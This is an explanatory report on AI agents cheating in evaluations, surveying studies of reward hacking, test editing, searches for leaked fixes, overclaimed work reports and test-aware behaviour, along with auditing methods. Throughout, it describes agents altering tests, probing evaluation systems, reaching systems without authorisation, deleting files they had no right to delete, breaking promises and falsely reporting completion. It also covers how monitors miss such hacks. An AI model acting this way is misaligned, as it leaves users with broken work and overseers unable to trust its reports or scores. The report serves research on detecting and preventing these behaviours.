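Suppose the building manager asks an agent to fix a booking system that lets two tenants reserve the laundry room for the same hour, and then runs a test suite on the result. The agent could repair the code, but the tests would also pass if it altered them, or if it found the expected answers and wrote the program to return them. If the manager never runs the tests, the agent could simply claim that they passed. Protecting the tests from the agent doesn't prevent this kind of false report.

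### Breaking the rules of a task

The UK AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the British government. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines cheating as an action that is outside a task's scope or forbidden by the rules, and that helps reach the goal through a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. The tasks require hacking, but each one limits what the model may attack and how. A second language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some of its runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems that were not the target, and some probed the evaluation software in case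 it leaked the answer. Cheating may be more common than the analysis found, since the second model can miss attempts.

More capable models did not cheat more often overall. AISI takes this to mean that how a developer trains a model matters a great deal, as well as the model's capability.

In one case, AISI had set up a task wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Other developers' tests have had worse results. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' real systems, after searching roughly 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations and then a further set that the search had missed.

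AISI also asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some mentioned the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks could be a misunderstanding. The models' written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating. In other runs, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

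AISI's definition of cheating is broader than reward hacking because it includes failed attempts. It also covers honest mistakes about the rules, so a cheating rate can include runs in which a model broke them unknowingly.

### How cheating obscures what a model can do

Cheating also makes a model's ability hard to measure, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tests a model to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

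METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. For example, a model that honestly solves three of ten long tasks, honestly fails two and cheats on five has a success rate of 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if those five tasks are excluded. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the five tasks honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Excluding them avoids both assumptions but discards half the results. In METR's data,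 exclusion removed every result for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR's standard method gives 11.3 hours, but METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

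METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. A developer that reports less cheating therefore also has to show that its monitors still work.

### Searching for the answer to hard problems

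Software tasks for training and testing agents usually come from real projects. A developer takes a project as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, gives the agent a description of the bug, and runs tests that pass only after a fix. If the developer is careless, the real fix is still in the project's stored history, and an agent can copy it.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether agents look for the fix even when there is none to find. The study used 20 tasks from three large open-source projects, with the later history removed and the network blocked. Eight models, including versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, attempted each task three times, and Claude Opus 4.8 served as a baseline. Gui did not count it as cheating when a model browsed the project's history in the ordinary way or remembered a fix from its training data.

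Nearly every model searched for the answer on some tasks. Agents typically began by trying to solve the task honestly. When they got stuck, they looked for later versions of the code in the project's history, and some then searched the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests.

The models were more likely to search for an answer when the task was harder. None of the eight did so when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice or add a missing label to an image format, but seven did on a harder task about debugging information in a compiler. This fits the earlier worked example, in which a shortcut becomes attractive when honest attempts usually fail.

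Gui measures difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between attempts, which picks out tasks that models solve only some of the time. Reward would vary little on a hopeless task, just as it would on a trivial one, so the study doesn't show what agents do when they have no chance of success. The study also records only whether a model searched in any of its three runs, so searching in one run counts the same as searching in all three.

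Some of the flagged behaviour may have been innocent. In a task about a build failure, every model inspected the machine's installed packages, which Gui accepts was probably ordinary engineering. This was the only behaviour flagged for Claude in the whole study. Some other searches through system folders, which the study puts in its most serious category, could also have been ordinary engineering.

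Whether copying a fix is cheating also depends on what the developer wants. Someone who just needs a broken program repaired may welcome a published fix, but a copied answer is useless for training or testing an agent's own ability to repair code. The agent may not know which the developer wants.

### Reports of work that did not happen

People who give an agent a long task rarely follow every step, so they depend on its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared these reports with records of what the agents did. In one case, a user's program could not find its database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist before the program looked for them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent found that its new routine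 discarded every instruction for creating a table.

The researchers sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records support, so some of these claims may have been true by luck. A report with one bad claim may also describe work that was mostly sound, so 37% is not the share of tasks that agents left undone.

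The researchers examined 339 claims from cases in which a user objected and the agent admitted the problem, and found that 69.3% overstated success. Resolving each case took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. These cases include only problems that users noticed, and a user who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to give the agent a bad rating for it.

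*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, describes a developer who specifically asked for verification. The agent replied that it had checked everything and that 10 out of 10 tasks were complete. The developer then tried the new feature, and it failed because the database lacked a column.

Records of real sessions don't always show what an agent could have done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a set of files, for example to check whether a payments service was ready for release, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The task was feasible because all the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers used the record of each run to work out which files the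 agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either falsely claimed to have read everything or did not mention the missed files. The table shows what some of the models did when their reviews were incomplete.

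| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually let the reader assume that it had read everything. Claude Opus 5 admitted more often that it had not, yet an evaluator who counted only explicit falsehoods would rate Grok-4.6 far better.

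The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. This is partly expected, since they read less. A comparison with agents that admitted skipping files would show more about the false claim itself. The claim is also harmful because it leaves the user with no reason to check the skipped files.

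The agents were not necessarily lying. An agent may lose track of what it has read, or repeat a false claim from a subagent, another agent to which it delegated part of the work. Smyth and colleagues found that requiring agents to delegate increased the number of files covered, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

When agents misreport their work, they seem to overstate what they finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, and the agents had claimed completion in all nine. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a program's output without ever having run the final version. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which agents admitted partial completion or failure. Random errors should sometimes lead an agent to understate its work, although this may be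 rare simply because an agent seldom finishes a job without knowing it.

### Why a grader might reward a false report

A simple calculation shows how training could produce this bias. Suppose an agent cannot finish a task. It earns h if it admits this, where h is any credit for honest partial work. If it claims to have finished, the grader catches the false claim with probability v and pays nothing, and otherwise pays the full reward of 1. The false claim earns 1 − v on average, so it beats honesty whenever

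v < 1 − h.

If honest partial work gets no reward, a false claim has a higher expected reward unless the grader catches every one. If honest partial work gets 0.3 of the full reward, the grader has to catch at least 70% of false claims to remove that advantage. The manager's program for checking summaries gave honest partial work no reward when the inspection date was missing.

This only matters if graders believe what they read, and the evidence is mixed. Yang and colleagues describe a model in a system called Qwen-AgentWorld that was trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. But they also cite a test in which fixed persuasive answers, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a GPT-4 model. Praise alone may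 not fool a judge that has a real answer to compare it with, but a plausible report on work the judge cannot see is harder to assess.

A grader with access to the records can do much better. Yang and colleagues built a detector that breaks a report into claims and compares each one with what the agent did before writing it. On 419 of the sampled reports, the detector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06 against the researchers' labels. The same underlying model scored about 13 points lower when given the same records but asked only in general terms to find unfaithful claims.

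### A shortcut or a habit of working for the grader

An agent that searches for a leaked fix may have learned only that repositories often contain one. Gui takes this view, and argues that the models picked up the search as a shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. If so, the habit need not affect anything else the agent does.

Several of Gui's observations fit this explanation. Different models used similar sequences of commands, and they kept searching even though the search never succeeded in the sealed environment. One DeepSeek model wrote that it seemed to be in a benchmark, and that people often build benchmarks from a copy of the project that may still contain the fix. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides independent evidence that training can teach such habits. It placed models in four kinds of environment with loopholes, and the models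 often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

However, Gui did not train any models or examine these models' training environments. The models could also have learned the search from text about software engineering or from published accounts of agents that cheated this way. And a model that reasons about how people build benchmarks is considering more than the repository it is working in.

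The other view is that training can teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one of their examples, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

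Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* points out that a model may always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how it is scored. A reward-seeker, on the other hand, behaves well as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, which makes it hard to detect.

To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented articles, papers and textbooks according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same coding tasks. If f is one of the two styles, the grader gap is

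(how often the model uses f when the grader prefers f and users prefer the alternative) − (how often it uses f when users prefer f and the grader prefers the alternative).

The gap is positive for a model that follows its grader, negative for one that follows its users, and about zero for one that ignores both. The articles need to describe opposing preferences for the grader and the users, because a helpful model that read only about the grader's taste might assume that users shared it.

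The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the articles described a conflict between users and developers, or between either of them and an invented EU regulation. So the later versions were not just more obedient to anyone described as an authority.

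In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then could not complete its task without it. The articles described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
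|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the articles. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed its behavior little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty had a large effect. We would expect this if the model already assumed that the grader rewarded completion.

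These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures may not describe any product that people used. The trend also varied between coding tests. Both sets of articles had the side effect of making the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team acknowledge that they never broadly compared the models' responses to unrelated prompts before and after this training, so they cannot rule out subtler changes.

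According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its employees and found that in about 1 in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. OpenAI offers a third explanation for this behaviour, which is that the model is too eager to complete the task and reads instructions too permissively. On that account, the model is trying to serve the user but is careless about the means. This could explain an unauthorised workaround, but it is less convincing for invented results, which no user wants.

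### Whether hacking spreads to worse conduct

Training a model to cheat on tests can change how it behaves elsewhere, which suggests that it learns more than a narrow shortcut. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, this training raised the grader gap on a harmless choice of coding style from 33 to 86 points, even though the choice offered no shortcut to exploit. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned the hacking as deeply.

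In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI tried to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Nobody outside Anthropic could examine its models or training environments, so the researchers used open ones. They trained four models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, on difficult programming problems whose tests had three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had learned about them beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents.

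Despite the instruction, all four models learned to hack in most of the runs where the prompt described the loopholes. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. Among the models that learned from documents alone, the highest average rate of misconduct across six tests was 12.8%, in one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of this came from one test, in which the model framed a colleague 65% of the time. In a second run with the same settings, the rate on that test was 39%.

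To check whether hacking was responsible, the researchers trained models in the same way with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse after learning to hack than after this honest training. The difference was less clear for the smaller one, because honest training had made it slightly worse too. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents about hacking with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack, but its misconduct fell. The documents had also made two of the models behave worse before reinforcement learning began, so they may account for part of the effect.

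A model that learns to cheat on tests can become worse in other ways, but does not always. Golechha and colleagues suggest that larger models might show the effect more strongly, or that their models had memorised the hacks instead of learning something general.

When trained with a KL penalty, the larger Olmo model still learned to hack, but it more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. Without the penalty, it tended to reason openly about the hack, and it also misbehaved more elsewhere. The researchers think that hacking that the reasoning doesn't mention may reflect memorisation, which would explain why it led to less misbehaviour elsewhere. The penalty may therefore limit the damage but make the hacking harder for trainers to find in the model's reasoning.

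### Experiments that could decide between the explanations

Nobody seems to have applied the method of contrasting beliefs to agents that search for leaked fixes. An evaluator could train two copies of such an agent, each on a different set of invented documents about its grader and its user. In one set, the grader accepts a fix from any source, while the user wants the agent to work it out from the code. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The evaluator could then give both copies Gui's sealed tasks, for which the three explanations predict different results.

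| What the agent has learned | Only the grader accepts a copied fix | Only the user accepts a copied fix |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow shortcut | Searches | Searches |
| A habit of working for the grader | Searches | Does not search |
| Eagerness to serve the user | Does not search | Searches |

Real agents would probably fall between these rows, and an agent could behave differently on another kind of task. Putting the preferences in the prompt would be cheaper than training on documents, but less reliable. Højmark and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 treated an open conflict between grader and user as a test, and wrote code in the user's preferred style.

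Even clear evidence that an agent is trying to satisfy the grader would not show why. The agent might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or use it to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks.

A second experiment would test where the habit comes from. A developer could train two copies of one model on the same repository tasks, with the real fix available to one copy and removed for the other. Both copies would then do sealed repository tasks and a very different task, such as Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. If Gui is right, only the copy trained with access to the fix should search for fixes, and both should report their file reviews equally honestly. If the copy trained with access also made more false claims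 about the files, it would have learned something broader than where to look for an answer. If both copies searched equally often, access to the fix at this stage of training could not be the cause.

The right fix depends on what the model has learned. Sealing the training environments should be enough to stop teaching a narrow shortcut, but a model that has learned to pursue whatever its grader rewards would keep doing so after the grader is repaired. Members of the OpenAI and Apollo team expect that tendency to strengthen each time a model notices a conflict between the reward and the intent and scores higher by following the reward. Inoculation prompting tries to remove that conflict by telling the model that the rewarded behaviour is intended.

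## Auditing a trained model before relying on it

A team can't choose a repair, or safely rely on a model, until it knows how often the model passes checks without doing what people asked. The team can't get that number from the training reward. The easiest other evidence to collect requires only the finished model and some prompts.

### Taking the constraint away

The auditor can start by repeating Yoon and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without the constraints, with graders scoring both only on how well they fulfill the request. Suppose the building manager's agent mentions the missing smoke alarms when it can write freely, but leaves them out when it has to use three bullet points. The agent can evidently find the hazard in the report, so the auditor should examine how the constraint affects the answer.

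Some constraints would make anyone's answer worse, so it helps to loosen them in steps. If the alarms are still missing when the limit is 200 words instead of 60, lack of space probably isn't the reason. A developer who kept a copy of the model from before reinforcement learning can also run the same prompts through that copy.

The comparison misses any fault that both answers share. A model that has learned to flatter people will probably do so with or without a word limit.

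### Grading again with more time and evidence

Next, the auditor draws a random sample of answers that the training grader has judged and has people grade them again. These people get information or time that the first grader lacked, such as the inspection report, the record of sent messages or an extra hour. They should not know what the first grader decided. The sample needs rejected answers as well as approved ones, or the auditor can't work out what share of wrong answers the grader approves.

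That rate can change a lot during training without anyone noticing. Suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after training, and the grader approves 80% of the right ones each time. It approves 40% of the wrong ones before training and 65% afterwards, close to the rise Wen and colleagues found in one of their reading experiments.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
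|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong and approved | 200 | 325 |
| Approved in total | 600 (60%) | 725 (72.5%) |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 67% | 55% |

Approval has risen by 12.5 points, although the model gives no more right answers than before. An approved answer is now barely more likely to be right than one picked at random. A team still using the grader's error rates from before training would calculate from the new approval figure that 81% of the answers were right.

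For agents, the extra evidence is mainly the full record of their actions. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes a second look at attempts on GSO, a benchmark that asks agents to make software run faster. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were hacks, and in 18% of attempts the hack passed the benchmark's correctness tests. Some agents deleted features to fake a speedup.

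In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 records of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but cheating contributed to more than a third of those passes. Excluding the passes that involved cheating, the success rate was 26.1%. Kouremetis contrasts the share of passes involving cheating with a NIST review that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from a similar benchmark. The two figures are not directly comparable, since NIST examined older runs and reported cheating as a share of all logs rather than of passes. NIST also warned that its review tool could miss cases, although people had confirmed every case it reported.

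An auditor who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss some reward hacks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from nearby metadata. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), 72% of the hacks in that study came with an explicit rationale in the reasoning, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, and the other 28% came with none. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, so auditors who rely on written reasoning may miss more hacks in the future.

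### Checks that training never used

People can regrade only a sample, so the auditor also needs automatic checks that the model has had no chance to learn, such as new types of constraint, a different rubric or a new test suite. Guo and colleagues' trap instructions and the panel of judges behind Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate are both examples. For the manager's summaries, the auditor could give each one to somebody who has not seen the inspection report and ask them whether the lift is safe to use. The second summary in the earlier example would fail this test because it only lists topics.

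Such a check stops being independent once the team acts on its results. If the team uses it to choose between ten training runs, they will tend to pick one that happens to do well on that check, so it helps to keep one set of tasks unused until the final decision.

New tests are good at catching a program that has memorised the answers to the old ones. They are less useful when both suites omit the same cases. For example, if neither suite has two tenants booking the laundry room at the same moment, a program that fails only in that case will pass both.

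In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of catching hacks on programming problems: tests the agent had not seen, an LLM judge, and a tool that detected edits to the test files. They checked each against human review. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the unseen tests added little. This is encouraging for teams that can't write more tests, but the problems were self-contained puzzles, where a judge can read the whole solution at once.

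### Tasks with no honest solution

All of these checks require someone to decide whether an answer is a hack. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid most of that work by using tests that an agent can't pass honestly. They took programming tasks with known tests and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one expected result is wrong; for example, a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different results for the same input. They prompt the agent to follow the written specification and to stop if a test is flawed. Any agent that passes has broken an instruction, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

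The tasks were 103 short puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. For the real bugs, the researchers checked that both the project's own fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. This check removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, which suggests that anyone who builds such tasks automatically should check them.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting tasks from real projects, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models on the conflicting tasks. OpenAI's models used more varied methods. GPT-5 once wrote a new kind of object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other agents counted how often a test called their function and returned a different result the second time.

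Zhong and colleagues also found that models cheated more on the impossible version of a task if the original was easy. Honest attempts at an impossible task always fail, so the original's difficulty can affect only how hard it is to cheat. An agent may need to understand a complicated project before it can cheat in it. This result therefore may not conflict with the earlier evidence that hard tasks encourage hacking.

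Because every pass is a known hack, the tasks can also test the monitors that an auditor uses elsewhere. On the short puzzles, two Claude models caught 86–89% of the cheating, consistent with Gabor and colleagues' findings. On the real projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one miss, the task was to stop using some outdated option names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority. The agent satisfied the test and called the change "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted that explanation. If an auditor knows that a monitor catches about half of all hacks, and it flags 10% of runs with no false alarms, the auditor can estimate the true rate at about 20%.

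The same idea works without any code. An auditor could remove the next inspection date from fifty reports and ask the manager's agent for its usual summary of each, which includes that date. Any next inspection date in the summaries would then be made up.

Impossible tasks show what a model does when an honest attempt is certain to fail. That situation may be rare in ordinary use, so a 54% cheating rate on these tasks doesn't mean that half of the model's normal work is fraudulent. The tasks also don't detect unsuccessful hacks. The results come from 2025 models, so they are weak evidence of how often current models cheat.

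### Rewording the task

Small changes in a prompt can greatly change these rates. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting puzzles. The loosest was to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. Since the agent couldn't do both, some of its passes may have been honest misreadings. But GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time with the next prompt, which left out the request to pass the tests. The strictest prompt included instructions to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to shape the code to pass it. With that prompt, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%.

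An auditor who tried only the strict prompt would have considered GPT-5 almost perfectly honest. That prompt also describes the trap the researchers set, which few real users would do. The wording mattered less on real projects, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66%.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a human had a larger effect there. GPT-5's hacking rate on the conflicting project tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. If a model hacks only when it has no way to report a problem, the people deploying it can prevent much of the hacking by giving it one.

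Kouremetis also tested stricter wording. The harshest version listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, and overall cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. An auditor who watched only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement. Four models cheated more under the harsher wording, but with 23 runs per model for each prompt, a few of these reversals could be due to chance.

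The auditor should therefore report the results for each wording, including one copied from real users, instead of a single rate. It is also useful to find that the rate barely changes between wordings, because this means the model's behaviour doesn't depend on a phrase that someone might leave out.

### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose an auditor watches 300 runs and finds no hacks. If the true rate of hacking is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the auditor can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this limit, so ruling out rates above one hack in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

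The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that AISI found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cybersecurity tests. A sample of 300 would almost certainly reveal cheating that common. Rarer hacks are harder to detect, yet an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day and hacks 1% of them still produces a hundred bad results daily.

The calculation assumes independent runs, but repeating one scenario gives no independent evidence about other scenarios. Suppose an agent always hacks in 5% of scenarios, perhaps those where the answer file is easy to find, and never hacks elsewhere. An auditor who runs 300 different scenarios, chosen at random, has about one chance in five million of missing this. With 60 scenarios run five times each, the chance is about 5%, and with one scenario run 300 times, it is 95%.

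Agents vary from run to run, so repeating a scenario shows how reliably an agent behaves in it. But if repeats of the same scenario tend to agree, 300 runs on 60 scenarios may provide little more information than 60 runs, and finding no reward hacking would then be consistent with a true rate of nearly 5%.

### A low score from a model that notices tests

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often leading models hack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results.

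| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts it as a hack if an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

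The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. If each scenario has one variant, each model had 125 runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is one of them. The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 4.1% and 62.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

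Three weeks earlier, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported a less reassuring result for one of the best-scoring models. In a honeypot, a task designed to tempt an agent into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

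On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Nearly all of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments. In those runs, it claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. Its account was so convincing that when peralice skimmed the runs, the grader seemed to have made a mistake.

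As a control, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on an ordinary benchmark task with a weak grader and raised the target score so that it would be difficult to reach honestly. The model exploited the grader, for instance by doing much of the work outside the part of the program that was timed. Overall, it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

The two measurements are compatible. Gray Swan's figure is an average over 25 scenarios, while the 34% comes from a single environment on which models were already known to cheat, so the rates could differ this much even if Fable 5.2 never recognised a test. If it does recognise tests, a low average is less informative. Suppose it cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% when it doesn't, and that it recognises 90% of test tasks but mistakes 10% of real ones for tests. Its measured rate would be about 10% and its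 rate in real use about 31%. A test score alone can't rule out such a gap, although the recognition rates here are invented and real work may offer fewer temptations than a honeypot.

A more innocent explanation for the drop is that the model took the added line, which mentions agent behaviour, as a hint that the user cared about how it reached the answer. BlueDot's threat of disqualification also reduced cheating, perhaps in the same way. An auditor could try a line saying that the environment is a speed benchmark. A model that behaves better in any test should still cheat less, while one that was responding to the hint should not.

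peralice calls the findings very tentative because the work took only a couple of days. Testing was expensive, so peralice tried only the wording change that had looked most telling in earlier work. peralice also changed the post's original title, "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid", after a reader's comment raised doubts about it.

Anthropic's own audit suggests that awareness of tests influences its latest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, a related model. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states, and had a judge score how far the model treated each situation as a test. This awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better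 or worse, or by how much.

A score of 4.1% is therefore good evidence that Fable 5.2 rarely hacks in Gray Swan's scenarios, as Gray Swan presents and grades them. It is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves on a long job that nobody appears to be watching. A high score is harder to dismiss, because a model that hacks in most scenarios under test conditions is unlikely to hack less when nobody appears to be checking.

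The auditor can estimate the difference for a particular model by running each scenario with and without signs that it is a test, and by building some scenarios from real files and requests. OpenAI's replay of its employees' coding tasks comes closer to ordinary use than a honeypot does. An agent could still recognise a replay if its tools return inconsistent results, so the auditor also needs to sample the records of work that people relied on.

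## Changing the training so that shortcuts stop paying

After an audit, a trainer can remove some shortcuts individually, for instance by deleting a leaked fix from a repository. Others come from a weakness in the grader, and removing one may only lead the model to another. In that case, the trainer can improve the reward, or keep the faulty reward and change what the model learns from it. Improving the reward is the natural first step because it also helps against shortcuts that nobody has noticed yet.

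### Giving the grader a critic

A grader who overlooks a mistake might catch it if somebody pointed it out. Kenton and colleagues tested this on the mathematics problems where their model had learned to fool a weaker judge. They trained the same model to also act as a critic, which argues against each solution before the judge decides. The solver's reward is r, the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the solution, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. The critic therefore gains by exposing mistakes that the judge would otherwise miss.

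With a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked about two points higher than without one, closing a little under half of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. The gain was small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more in practice because a team without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Only the solver trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution.

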